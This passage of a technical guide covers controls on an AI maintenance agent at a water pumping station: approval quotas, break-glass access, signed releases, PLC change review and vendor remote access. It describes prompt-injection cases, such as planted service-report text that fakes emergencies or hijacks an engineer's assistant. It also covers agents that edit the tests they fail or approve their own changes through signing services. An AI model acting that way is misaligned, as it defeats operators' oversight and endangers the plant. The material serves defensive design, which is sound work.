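Steve Tidwell, who directs threat management at an aerospace and defence company, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that human approval creates a false sense of security. An agent may process thousands of data points a second, far more than any reviewer can follow. People also tend to trust automated suggestions over their own judgement (automation bias). He gives the example of a reviewer who has to spot a 0.05-millimetre deviation in a 10,000-line log. He proposes that people audit the rules that govern agents rather than individual transactions.

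Tidwell offers no measurements, but the log example is convincing. Nobody should expect a supervisor to read everything an agent has read or to reconstruct why it made a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

Approving an escalation is a different task, because the supervisor has to judge one proposed change to one setpoint, with the relevant readings next to it, and nothing happens until the supervisor answers. Tidwell's own scheme sends an agent's unusual requests to a human supervisor, and early in deployment it requires a person to approve every recommendation. The disagreement is about how many decisions should reach a person, and which ones.

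Sorting requests by consequence already removes most of the routine ones, and the policy engine rejects requests outside the rules before anyone sees them.

The company can also limit how often the agent may ask for approval. If a careful review takes ten minutes and the supervisor can spare 30 minutes per eight-hour shift, the supervisor has time for three requests. An agent that sent one request a minute would send 480 in a shift, leaving less than four seconds to review each.

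A limit of three requests per shift needs a few supporting rules:

- The policy engine counts requests from sub-agents towards the same limit. Otherwise the agent could start ten sub-agents and send 30 requests.
- Each request may contain only a few related changes, or the agent could pack a week's work into one long form.
- A request that nobody answers expires. If silence counted as approval, a flood of requests would be an easy way to get one through.
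- A refused request may not come back until a relevant fact has changed.

An attacker who has misled the agent could still fill the quota with harmless requests and delay a useful one. To prevent this, the duty engineer can reorder the queue or remove requests from it. Requests from staff should go through a separate queue.

Automation bias can persist even when the supervisor sees few requests. After 20 sensible requests in a row, the supervisor may approve the next one out of habit. Test requests help here too, because they make bad requests less rare. For important values, the service could ask the engineer to enter the lowest acceptable flow before showing the agent's figure. An engineer who has just entered 40 is more likely to question a request for 35.

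### Approval by other agents

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "multi agent approval" for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a person as well when the stakes are high. Agents answer quickly at any hour and don't get tired, so they could save the approvers a lot of work.

Their mistakes, however, may be far from independent. Two copies of one model have the same training and weaknesses, and a planted instruction that deceives one will often deceive the other. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a reviewing agent misses 10% of bad requests and that copies of it share 80% of their misses. Under the beta-factor model, two copies would let through 8.04% of bad requests. Ten copies would still let through 8%, barely better than one copy, even though the log would show ten approvals.

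The agencies warn that one compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and the way they reach consensus. In one of their scenarios, agents under strain produce false outputs that other agents accept as true. If the maintenance agent writes "the duty engineer has confirmed the limits" in its request, a reviewing agent may treat the sentence as fact and repeat it in its own approval. A human approver who reads both texts would see what look like two sources for the claim, although the reviewing agent only copied it from the request.

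An agent run by another company, on a different model and with its own keys, is a better reviewer. It passes the test for self-approval because the maintenance agent cannot use, issue or reset the reviewer's credentials. But the maintenance agent can still influence the reviewer through the text of the request, so the reviewer should receive only the structured fields and the plant data from the operators' system, not the stated reason or the service reports. Even then, models from different suppliers may miss some of the same problems if they were trained on similar material.

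The company can test how much a reviewing agent adds. The useful measure is how many of the bad requests that people miss the agent catches. Suppose a human approver and a reviewing agent each examine the same 200 bad requests, and the human misses 20 while the agent misses 40. The outcome depends on how far those misses overlap:

| Of the human's 20 misses, the agent also misses | Bad requests that both miss | Combined miss rate |
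|---|---|---|
| 4, as independence would predict | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| 16 | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| 20 | 20 of 200 | 10%, no better than the human alone |

The agent catches 80% of the bad requests in every row, so its accuracy alone would not show the difference. The company should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes either model. It should also include planted instructions among the test requests, because ordinary mistakes don't test how the reviewing agent copes with an attacker.

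At the station, approval by another agent might suit a change to a maintenance report, which staff can easily restore. An agent's approval should not replace either person's for requests (a), (b) or (c), since each is an escalation. A reviewing agent can still examine those requests first, as long as it can only refuse them or add a warning. However, approvers may start to assume that a request without a warning is safe.

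### Emergency access when approvers are out of reach

Sometimes a plant needs a change and the approvers don't answer. In the illustrative figures, 3% of requests lack two reachable approvers even when three people are trained. A request from the agent then waits or expires. Pump 1 wears a little more, but the station keeps working as it did before.

A person may not be able to wait. Stopping the pumps should never require approval, but other urgent actions need more access than an operator normally has. Suppose that pump 2 fails at 02:00 and the reservoir is draining. The operator wants to raise the flow of pump 1 above the usual limit for operators, but the supervisor's phone is off. Emergency access, often called break-glass access after the glass over a fire alarm, lets the operator act alone under strict conditions:

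1. The operator takes a hardware key from a sealed box in the control room and logs in with a personal PIN, so that the record names a person.
2. The approval service grants a fixed set of permissions, such as writing the flow setpoints within the pumps' physical limits, for 30 minutes. It does not allow changes to the rule file or the list of approvers.
3. The service immediately alerts the supervisor, the engineer and the security team.
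4. It logs every command in a place where the operator cannot edit or delete it.
5. When the time is up, the access ends and an operator checks which values the plant should keep. An automatic return to the old setpoint could cut the water supply in the middle of the emergency.
6. The next working day, someone who was not involved reviews the log and seals a new key in the box.

ISA's supervisor override is similar. It lasts for a set time or sequence of events, and ISA describes it as controlled and audited. But it requires a supervisor, so it doesn't help when nobody can reach the supervisor. It could also undermine dual approval if one supervisor could use it to approve an agent's request alone. The policy engine should therefore accept an override only for actions that a person carries out.

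The agent must not use emergency access, however urgent the situation looks. An attacker who can plant text in its input can fake an emergency, and the agent might mistake a faulty sensor reading for a real one. If the agent gained more access whenever approvers were unreachable, an attacker could also get it that access by jamming the phone network. The agent should instead raise the alarm and show the operator the readings behind it.

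A written rule is not enough to keep the agent from using emergency access. The operator should use a terminal that the agent cannot control. The approval service can also suspend the agent's write permissions until the emergency ends, so that the agent and the operator don't both change the same setpoint. The self-approval test should include the emergency key. If the agent can read a backup PIN stored in the maintenance mailbox and operate a terminal where someone has left the key plugged in, it controls emergency access too.

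Frequent use of the box is a warning sign, so the reviewer should count the uses and ask what caused each one. If operators open it every week because the second approver is never available, the station in practice has one-person approval. With 200 requests a year, a station that needs both of its two approvers would lack an approver about 38 times, compared with about six times if any two of three could approve. Training a third approver would make operators much less tempted to treat an inconvenient delay as an emergency.

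## Signed engineering changes for controllers and edge gateways

The change in request (a) fits on one screen, but request (c), for a new version of the analytics application on GW-1, may involve thousands of lines of code, which a build service must turn into an installable file. Someone could alter the code after the engineer has read it or swap the finished file on its way to the gateway. A signed change is a file with a cryptographic signature that the receiving device checks before accepting the file. The signature lets GW-1 detect a swapped file, and signed records of the earlier steps can reveal altered code.

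### Hashes, signatures and keys

The digest that ties an approval to one action is the output of a hash function, and engineers often call the digest a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one setpoint or a whole application. A digest doesn't show who made a file, because anyone can compute one. An attacker who can replace both the file and the digest published beside it can make the two match.

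A digital signature links the file to a person or machine. The signer's private key, called the signing key, produces a signature from the file's digest, and a mathematically related public key checks it. If anyone changes a single byte of the file, the check fails.

A hardware key store is a device that holds the signing key and makes signatures on request. It may be a personal token on a key ring or a hardware security module (HSM) in a server room. An intruder cannot simply copy the key out of it, but a program with permission to send it requests can still obtain signatures. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) aims to stop several attacks, including one in which an attacker asks an HSM to sign a malicious copy of a package. Being able to use a key therefore counts the same as holding it in the test for self-approval.

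Public keys aren't secret, but they need protection against changes. If the agent can add its own public key to the list GW-1 trusts, the gateway will accept the agent's signature.

### Request (c) from draft to installation

Suppose GW-1 runs version 4.1 of the application and the agent proposes version 4.2.

| Step | What happens | What the agent may do | Key it must never reach |
|---|---|---|---|
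| Draft | The agent stores its code in an area for proposals | Write and revise the proposal | Any key that can change the approved code |
| Build | A separate build service turns the code into an installable file | Read error messages | The key that signs build records |
| Test | A test machine runs the engineers' tests and a simulation | Read results and suggest tests | The key that signs test results |
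| Review | An engineer compares version 4.2 with the version running on GW-1 | Answer questions | The engineer's key for accepting code |
| Sign | Two of three authorised people sign the release | See that the release is waiting | The three release keys |
| Install | GW-1 checks the signatures, version and target | Read the outcome | The keys that decide whom GW-1 trusts |
| Keep a way back | GW-1 stores version 4.1 | Report a fault | The key that authorises a return to 4.1 |

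The agent must not supply the finished file itself, because few people can tell whether a compiled program matches its source code. Attackers exploited this gap when they broke into the build environment of CCleaner, a computer cleanup tool, and inserted a backdoor into a version that users downloaded more than 2 million times. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the backdoor. The water company could build version 4.2 on two separate machines and compare the digests, provided that the same code always produces the same bytes.

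Engineers have to control the required tests, because an agent that could edit them could remove the one its code fails. The simulation might replay a year of pressure and vibration readings, including past episodes of cavitation and a week when a sensor was broken.

The reviewing engineer compares the proposal with what GW-1 is running, not with the agent's previous draft, because over ten drafts each small difference may look harmless. Suppose version 4.2 adds a formula for detecting cavitation, updates a software library and changes one configuration line so that the application can write to PLC-1 as well as read from it. The configuration change is the most dangerous of the three and the easiest to overlook. The library update may bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody at the company has read, so the engineer could ask for it as a separate change.

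The people who sign see a short release record:

```
application:  pump-analytics 4.2
replaces:     4.1
install on:   GW-1 only
file digest:  c19f... (the full digest has 64 characters)
may read:     flow, pressure and vibration data
may write:    nothing on any controller
valid:        7 days
```

The digest ties the record to one file. The lines on reading and writing have an effect only if GW-1 runs the application under an account with exactly those permissions. The "replaces" line matters if an engineer installs an urgent fix, version 4.1.1, while 4.2 is waiting for signatures. The reviewed comparison is then out of date, and installing 4.2 might undo the fix, so GW-1 should reject 4.2 and send the change back for review.

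### What the gateway checks before installing

A valid signature can belong to an old file. An attacker might offer GW-1 version 3.9, which the company signed years ago and later found to have a security flaw. The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification that guards against this and similar attacks. It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role names the keys that the other roles use.
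- The targets role lists the digests of the files that devices may install. The station's release keys belong here.
- The snapshot role records the current version numbers of those lists.
- The timestamp role is an automated process that regularly re-signs a statement of the latest snapshot.

GW-1 ships with a trusted root file. To check for an update, it fetches any newer root files, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets lists, and finally the application itself. It checks the signatures at each stage and rejects any list with a lower version number than one it has already accepted. This blocks the attempt to bring back version 3.9. An attacker could instead keep replaying today's lists so that GW-1 never receives a new security fix. Because the timestamp list soon expires, GW-1 can detect this attack as long as its clock is right.

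TUF also forbids using online keys, meaning keys that automated processes use, in any role that devices ultimately trust for files they install. The timestamp key is online, but someone who steals it can't add a file to the targets list. A key that the agent or the build pipeline can use is also an online key, so it must not authorise software for GW-1. Uptane, a vehicle software standard, applies the same four roles to updates of a car's built-in computers, which resemble industrial controllers more closely than office machines do.

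Even with protection against old versions, the station needs a way to return to version 4.1 if 4.2 crashes at night. TUF compares the version numbers of its lists, not those of the applications, so the signers can restore 4.1 by issuing a newer list that names it, but two of them must be awake to do so. For the first few days after the update, the company could also let GW-1 return to its stored copy if 4.2 fails to start or an operator on site requests it. This exception should cover only the immediately preceding version and should expire, or an attacker could crash each new version to bring back an old flaw.

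### Two signatures out of three

At the station, the duty engineer, the shift supervisor and the security officer each hold a release key on a personal token. Any two of them can release an application.

| Signatures that arrive with version 4.2 | Valid signers | GW-1's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and supervisor, both for digest c19f... | 2 | Install |
| Engineer, twice | 1 | Refuse |
| Engineer for c19f..., supervisor for an earlier build | 1 | Refuse |
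| Engineer and the build service | 1 | Refuse |
| Engineer and supervisor, for a record that names another gateway | 2 | Refuse, wrong target |

Counting signers is easy to get wrong. TUF requires a device to count each key only once, but a flaw in go-tuf, a version of TUF in the Go programming language, let one key count several times. The test added with go-tuf's *fix(verify)* describes the attack. An older version of the software had given Alice's only key several identifiers, so she could meet a two-person threshold by signing a new root file twice, under a different identifier each time. A company can check its own gateway by sending it a file that one person has signed twice.

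The threshold also has to allow for lost keys, which Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes as more likely than leaked ones. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost each year, independently of the other keys.

| Rule | A thief obtains enough keys | The company can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
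| Three of three | 0.0008% | 14% |

A two-of-three signing threshold is a reasonable compromise, but it adds little protection if all three tokens are kept in the same drawer. The root keys can be used to replace a lost or stolen release key, so they need even better protection. A new root file must have enough signatures to satisfy both the old rule and the new one. If thieves obtain enough root keys, TUF's guidance is to assume that the thieves have already installed malware, and recovery is then nearly impossible.

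Suppose the company no longer wants to collect signatures, so it moves all three release keys into an HSM behind a signing service. The pipeline sends every finished build to the service, which returns two valid signatures from two different keys, and GW-1 installs the file.

The agent can submit code, the pipeline builds whatever arrives and sends it to the signing service, and the service signs with all three keys. Under the test for self-approval, the agent therefore controls all three keys. It can release its own software even though the HSM worked as intended and no key ever left it. Requiring three signatures instead of two would not prevent this.

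The company can still have the build service automatically sign a statement of which code produced which file, using a separate key. GW-1 requires this signature but never counts it towards the two release signatures. The release keys stay on personal tokens, and each release signature needs a physical touch from someone who has read the release record on a screen the agent cannot control.

### Records of how the file was made

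A person who signs digest c19f... also needs evidence that the file came from the reviewed code. The in-toto framework provides this evidence through a signed plan, called the layout, and a signed record of each step. The layout defines the required steps, who may perform each one and how files pass between them. Each record lists the digests of the step's input and output files.

At the station, the build record would list the reviewed code as input and c19f... as output, and the test record would have to list c19f... as its input. If someone swapped the file between building and testing, the digests would not match. The layout can also require two build machines to produce the same result.

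Signing individual parts is not enough. In an example from Torres-Arias and colleagues, attackers redirected people downloading the Linux Mint operating system to an altered disk image in which every package was signed. In their analysis of three in-toto deployments, the framework could have addressed between 83% and 100% of the past attacks they examined. The designers made this assessment themselves using known attacks, so it doesn't show how well the framework would work against attackers who adapt. It also assumes that nobody steals the key that signs the layout. An agent with that key could delete the review step, and every remaining record would still pass.

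SLSA is a set of graded requirements for the same chain. Its *Build* track covers provenance, the record of which code and process produced a file. At level 1 the record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2 a hosted build platform signs it. Level 3 adds isolation between builds and keeps the platform's signing key away from user-defined build steps. The station needs level 3 because the agent's proposal may include a build script, which on a weaker platform might read the key and forge a record for another file.

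Level 4, the highest level of SLSA's *Source* track, requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to the final version of a change. An engineer who writes a change counts as one of the two, so a change written by the agent needs two human reviewers. Any edit made during the review also needs review, and approval for a test area doesn't carry over to the release.

The track has an exception that could undo this protection. SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates libraries, from two-person review if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. The company should not exempt a maintenance agent, even if it seems to meet that condition, because an attacker who plants a sentence in a service report can change what the agent writes without changing its identity or code.

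### Changes to controller logic

If version 4.2 fails, the station loses some analysis, but a new program on PLC-1 can change the pump's behaviour within one scan. The program therefore needs a broader review, called management of change. Before anyone alters the process, its equipment or its control logic, the plant documents the reason and the hazards and decides who must authorise the change. US safety rules for plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119) require written procedures for this, covering the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and health, the operating instructions, the time it will take and the authorisation. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt, so the agent should not decide whether its own change counts as equivalent.

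Suppose the agent drafts logic that starts pump 1 more slowly. The engineers would ask what happens if the power fails halfway through a start, whether pump 2 might start at the same time, and what the operators need to know. They would load the program when the reservoir is full and someone is on site. They would also plan how to restore the old program. It may handle stored values or running timers differently, so restoring it in the middle of a start could be as risky as leaving the new one in place.

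After loading the program onto PLC-1, the company should regularly read it back and compare it with the approved copy. Operators legitimately change some values, such as setpoints, so the comparison needs a separate list of permitted ranges for those values.

An attacker can defeat the comparison. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, replaced a component of the engineering software so that engineers who read back the controller's program did not see the added code. In 2022 the security company Claroty disclosed a flaw in Rockwell's Logix controllers, which stored the readable program separately from the compiled code they ran. An attacker could change the compiled code and leave the readable version intact. The company operating the controllers should also compare the compiled code, using a computer that neither the agent nor the everyday engineering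 workstation can control.

Newer controllers, such as Siemens's S7-1500 and Rockwell's ControlLogix 5580, check the manufacturer's signature on firmware, the controller's built-in software. That check doesn't show whether two people at the plant approved the control program. Older controllers such as the Siemens S7-300, one of the types Stuxnet attacked, accept program blocks without any signature.

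For such a controller, the enforcement point in front of PLC-1 can verify the two signatures and load the program, as long as the firewall blocks programming commands from every other source. Someone who plugs a laptop directly into the controller bypasses this check, unless a physical switch keeps programming mode off.

### What standards and laws require

Part 4-2 of IEC 62443 requires components at security level 2 and above to verify that an update is authentic and unaltered before installing it, while level 1 components only have to support updates. A manufacturer's signature can meet the verification requirement, so a certified gateway may still be unable to check who at the plant approved a change.

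Control CM-14 in NIST's SP 800-53 goes a little further. It requires organisations to block the installation of software and firmware components they select unless each component is signed with a certificate the organisation has approved. The wording does not exclude an automatic signing service, so a file that no person has examined complies if the pipeline's certificate is approved.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, covers configuration changes in CIP-010. The standard applies to power companies, not waterworks. Under version 4, in effect since October 2022, owners of the more important systems must authorise and document changes to a recorded baseline. Before installing an operating system, firmware, commercial or open-source software, or a security patch, they must verify its source and integrity if the supplier offers a way to do so. Custom software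 is part of the baseline but exempt from this check, and an application written by an agent would probably count as custom. For the most critical systems, owners must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. NERC has since adopted a fifth version, adapted to virtual machines, so owners should confirm which one applies to them.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must record interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not. Records of the safety software versions loaded after the sale must cover five years. The regulation does not require signatures or approval by two people, so an owner who wants them should write them into the purchase contract.

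### Control code written by language models

*LLM4PLC*, one of the earlier research systems, adds a compiler and a model checker to a language model. A model checker searches the states a program can reach for any that violate a stated property. In the team's 2024 tests, these additions raised the share of successfully generated programs from 47% to 72%. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the exact figures are less certain than the finding that such checks help.

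In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf note that a high share of the code that newer systems write in Structured Text, a common PLC language, compiles. Their own assistant has graduated access to tools, from chat up to deployment, and the engineer controls every step with a real-world effect.

Code that compiles can still be wrong. Suppose a program should start pump 2 ten seconds after pump 1 fails, but it restarts the timer in every scan. The program compiles, but pump 2 never starts. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluates programs scan by scan, which can expose such an error.

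Some systems make verification a condition of finishing the task. In *SemaPLC* (2026), an agent's work counts as complete only under an explicit rule that links the program to a verdict on it. The paper also notes that formal verification checks only specified properties, and only in the kinds of program the tool supports. If no engineer specifies that pump 2 must start within 15 seconds, the faulty timer can pass the model checker.

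Malicious code is a different problem because it may behave correctly in every ordinary test. A logic bomb stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a certain date or an unusual combination of readings. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses formal verification to search for logic bombs and work out which inputs would trigger them. A plant could run this kind of check on an agent's drafts in case a planted instruction led the agent to include one.

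### Approved, installed and still wrong

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain bytes, but not that those bytes do what the engineers intended or that the result is safe. An installer's success message may mean only that it copied a file. At the station, the company should therefore read back the digest of the running application, run it on a recording of known cavitation, and confirm that the application's account still cannot write to PLC-1.

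*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around this distinction. In its main example, an agent redesigns a cooling plate for a battery. The design program reports that it has saved the file, but the cooling channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide instead of the required 1.6. The researchers ran 29 hazardous changes through four versions of a control system, each stricter than the one before.

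| What the control system relied on | Hazardous changes accepted, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Success messages and report labels | 29 |
| Also object versions and conditional writes | 26 |
| Also isolation of new designs and a version check before activation | 22 |
| Also engineering rules, including checks of actual effects | 0 |

In the strictest version, the system confirmed a violation in 22 cases, held four because it lacked a required fact, and sent three back because the official design had changed in the meantime.

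Wang and colleagues tested a fixed set of known faults against rules meant to cover them, so the result of 0 of 29 shows that the software followed its specification. They stress that this is not a safety probability. The 29 cases are not a random sample of real hazards, so the result can't be used to estimate the true failure rate. Even if they were, a count of zero would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

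Their tests with real design tools show how a known problem can fail to reach the checker. An agent's work led to 49 accepted changes, 18 of them to a mounting bracket. All 18 bracket records contained a warning that the new design had not preserved the mounting interface. The software that sent the records to the checker replaced this warning with a fixed "match", and a later audit script still passed 17 of the 18. According to the recorded dimensions, one bracket had a hole that extended 3.7 millimetres beyond the edge of the plate.

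In a later test, the system accepted a cooling plate whose channels were 2.4 millimetres wide instead of 1.6. It had checked the number of channels, the wall thickness and the number of mounting holes, but nobody had included channel width in the checks. Signatures on these designs would have been valid. The experiments involved design and simulation software, not PLCs or gateways, but a release at the station could fail in the same ways.

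The company can list the required checks in the release record and show the signers which ones have run, with the original results. A missing result should block the release, although this can delay good changes. Wang and colleagues made four required readings unavailable at random, each 20% of the time, and their system held 55.5% of the good changes until the readings returned. When they changed it to treat missing readings as passes, it let through 48 hazardous changes in 200 runs. Waiting is the better choice for the analytics application because version 4.1 keeps running in the meantime.

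## Opening and closing remote-access paths

Request (b) would give the pump's vendor a remote connection to GW-1 to examine vibration data. If the supervisor grants it, commands typed at the vendor's office will have a route to the station, which they don't have now, even though no station account gains a permission and no new program runs at the station.

*CIP-005* is the power grid's standard for network access. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) explains that one of the standard's main rules is meant to control the "reachability" of systems by filtering traffic before it gets to them.

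An engineer can measure how much access a new path adds by listing the devices each outside party can reach before and after it opens. Request (b) covers one device, GW-1, which also exchanges data with PLC-1 and PLC-2. If the vendor can start connections from GW-1, the path adds all three devices to the vendor's list.

The vendor may leave the diagnosis to an AI agent in its own cloud. The station would then have opened a route for a program whose model, instructions and keys belong to another company. If the maintenance agent can message the vendor's agent, it could ask for a command it isn't allowed to send itself, which would make the vendor's agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

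### The forms a path can take

| Form | What changes | What people overlook |
|---|---|---|
| VPN tunnel, an encrypted link between networks | A distant computer behaves as if it were on the station's network | The tunnel may lead to every device there |
| Firewall rule | The firewall passes traffic that it used to block | A rule added for a test may have no end date |
| Vendor connection | Another company's staff or software can log in | The vendor controls who uses its account |
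| Outbound link that accepts commands | A program at the station contacts an outside server and acts on the replies | No inbound rule changes |

The outbound link is the hardest to notice. Many firewalls block connections that start outside but allow those that start inside, and once a connection is open, data can flow both ways. Suppose GW-1 contacts the vendor's cloud every minute to upload readings, and the cloud replies with a new configuration. The firewall records only outbound connections, yet the vendor can change how GW-1 works. An agent that can start a program on GW-1 could create such a link without changing the firewall's settings. The station should therefore also block outbound connections by default and allow only the few destinations it needs.

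In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise owners to ask whether such a product can work on-premises or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

A remote user can also operate an older controller that has only a serial port (a simple cable connection for one device) if someone attaches a converter that links the port to the network. NERC's drafters extended their definition of remote access to cover such converters.

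### Opening the path for request (b)

The agent's request might look like this:

```
purpose:  examine pump 1 vibration records
user:     one named engineer at the vendor
device:   GW-1, vibration viewer only
may do:   read
opens:    Tuesday 13:00
closes:   Tuesday 15:00
```

The station has assigned the shift supervisor and the duty engineer to approve outside access. Before approving, one of them phones the vendor to confirm that it expects the session. The phone number has to come from the contract, because a sentence planted in a service report could be the source of both the request and a false number.

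Until now, the supervisor has opened vendor connections by hand. A small firewall service can do this more reliably if it accepts requests only from the approval service. It should be able to write only one kind of rule, which lets a specified vendor address reach the jump host until a specified time. Then even a mistaken approval cannot create a route around the jump host.

The agent must have no account on this service and no route to the management interface where administrators change the firewall's rules. CIP-005-8 will require power companies to allow only necessary communications to such interfaces, and NERC counts central stations that administer several firewalls among them. If a water company manages 40 pumping stations from one console, anyone who controls that console can open a path into all 40.

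At 13:00 the vendor's engineer logs in to the jump host with a personal account and a second factor, such as a hardware token. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide published in April with four other US departments and agencies, recommends a jump host as the only entry point for remote access, with multifactor authentication and continuous monitoring. Zero trust means that a system checks each request by identity and context instead of trusting whatever is already on the network. The guide also suggests products that record sessions and limit their duration.

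The vendor's laptop connects only to the jump host, which opens a separate connection to the viewer on GW-1. Encryption on the first connection ends at the jump host, so the station can inspect and record the traffic there. According to NERC, requiring encryption all the way to the protected system would hinder that inspection.

The jump host is exposed because it has to accept connections from people who haven't logged in yet. CIP-005-8 therefore adds two rules to stop an intruder who takes it over from going further. A virtual jump host must not share a processor or memory with the systems it protects, and its traffic to them must pass through the protected network's access controls. Under the first rule, the station can't run the jump host on the same server as the operators' screens.

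An operator watches the session live and can end it at once if, for example, the vendor leaves the vibration viewer and opens GW-1's network settings. Automatic monitoring may detect misuse too late. CISA and its partners note that internal network monitors typically don't detect misuse of remote access until the intruder starts sending malicious commands.

A person can follow another person's mouse clicks, but not an agent making 50 calls a second. If the vendor wants to use its own agent, the request should say so, and the jump host should limit the agent to named read operations at a fixed rate. The recording goes to storage that is outside the control network and can't send anything back into it, as CISA recommends for logs. The maintenance agent can't edit the recording there.

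### Closing it and checking that it is gone

At 15:00 the firewall service automatically removes its rule. That may not end the vendor's session, because many firewalls check their rules only when a connection starts. The vendor could remain logged in all evening while the rule list looks correct. The service must therefore also end the open connection and disable the vendor's account.

NERC's *CIP-005-7 Implementation Guidance* (2020) lists several ways to end a vendor's access, including disabling a token or certificate, suspending the account, blocking the vendor's addresses and unplugging the network cable. Blocking an address doesn't end access if the vendor can connect from another one, and suspending one account leaves any other account working. Unplugging the cable stops everything that depends on it, including data the operators may need.

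Any operator should be able to close a path early without approval. Closing it is usually safe during a read-only session like this one. But if the vendor is installing software, closing the path suddenly could leave GW-1 partly updated, so the operator should know beforehand how to restore the old version.

After closing the path, a program that the agent cannot control makes four checks:

1. It compares the firewall's rules with the copy saved before 13:00.
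2. It asks the jump host and GW-1 for their open sessions and confirms that the vendor has none.
3. It tries to connect from a test computer outside the station and expects to fail.
4. It looks on GW-1 for new accounts, programs, scheduled tasks and outbound connections.

The last check is needed because the vendor, or an intruder using the vendor's account, could have installed a support tool that contacts an outside server every night, and the first three checks would miss it. The connection test should stop at the jump host and GW-1, since CISA and its partners warn that active scanning can knock old devices offline.

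If the vendor needs two hours a month, the path is open about 0.3% of the time. An attacker who has stolen the vendor's password can still wait for the next window, so short windows don't replace the second factor or live supervision. Approval must also be quick. The April guide warns that late access can lead to "shadow IT", tools that staff install without permission. A technician who has to wait three days for an approved connection may install a remote-control program on GW-1 instead.

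### What the standards require

IEC 62443 covers access from untrusted networks in two requirements: SR 1.13 of Part 3-3, for whole control systems, and NDR 1.13 of Part 4-2, for network devices such as firewalls. Both have an enhancement called explicit access request approval, which lets the system or device deny requests from an untrusted network unless an assigned role has approved them. As with dual approval, the owner should state that only people may hold this role. The enhancement applies to requests from outside, so it doesn't stop an agent inside the plant from adding a firewall rule. Whether the agent can add one depends on its access to the firewall's management interface.

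A water company can also borrow from NERC's rules. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025) summarises the version in force for Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas. Interactive remote access must go through an intermediate system (the standard's term for a jump host), with multifactor authentication and encryption that ends at that system. Under these rules, a company must also be able to see and disable a vendor's active sessions, whether a person or a system is connected. For systems that control electronic or physical access, such as firewalls and door controllers, it must be able to end a vendor's connection and control whether the vendor can reconnect.

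The vendor rules cover machines because the earlier version left a gap. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, warned that where the rules for interactive access did not apply, a machine could reach a grid control system without credentials, encryption or a jump host, as quoted by Alrich (2016), who blogs about these standards. ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional bodies that check compliance, suggests in *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirements in Depth Part 2* (2019) that the rules also respond to the December 2015 attack in which Ukrainian grid operators lost control of their systems.

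Part of the gap may remain for a company's own agent. The old and new definitions of interactive remote access in NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) both cover access "by a person" and exclude process communication between systems. An agent is not a person, but it may use a remote desktop as a person does. If a company classed its agent's sessions as communication between systems, it could argue that the jump-host and multifactor rules did not apply.

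Auditors may not accept that argument. According to ReliabilityFirst's *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019), auditors look for firewall rules that allow any protocol capable of interactive access from somewhere other than an intermediate system. This check would catch an agent that uses a remote desktop without going through the jump host, but it might miss one that sends commands through a programming interface. The pumping station's operators can avoid the question by treating every agent session as interactive.

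FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved CIP-005-8 in March. NERC's *CIP-005-8* requires companies to permit only needed communications and to document the reason for each. Some of its rules, including the one on management interfaces, make an exception for equipment that cannot comply. Companies would decide for themselves whether the exception applied and what to do instead, and would not have to report it. FERC objected to the lack of oversight and ordered NERC to write criteria for the exception and to require companies to report using it, though not to get prior approval.

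The new version should take effect on 1 July 2028, because the order sets the date as the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse* gives the same date for a standard approved in the same order, but Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 for the new version. Companies may adopt the new version early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the order takes effect.

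A small pumping station is more like the grid's low-impact sites, which have lighter rules. In a separate order, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which adds controls to authenticate remote users at those sites.

### An agent inside an engineer's session

Suppose the duty engineer connects from home to look into an alarm. The engineer has permission, uses a second factor and goes through the jump host to the engineering workstation. There, the engineer starts an AI assistant that can read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. The engineer asks it why pump 1 is noisy. The assistant opens a service report that contains a planted instruction and starts to change the flow setpoint on PLC-1.

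Station staff approved this path for a person whose training and judgement they knew. The assistant never requested access, so no policy engine or supervisor checked whether it should have any. As with an open approval session, every log entry names the engineer, and the test for self-approval has to count everything the engineer can do there as something the assistant can do.

The jump host is unlikely to detect whether the engineer or an AI assistant is controlling a session. ReliabilityFirst points out that a company cannot determine which software on a remote computer starts a session, because only the communication protocol is visible. An assistant's mouse movements arrive through the same protocol as the engineer's. If the assistant runs on the engineering workstation, its commands start inside the protected network, so NERC's definition doesn't count them as remote access.

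An assistant on the workstation may also add a new remote-access path. If its model runs in the cloud, the workstation sends out screenshots and receives the next actions in reply. The computer that can reprogram both pumps then accepts commands over an outbound connection.

The station has three remedies, each with a different weakness:

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it misses | What it costs |
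|---|---|---|---|
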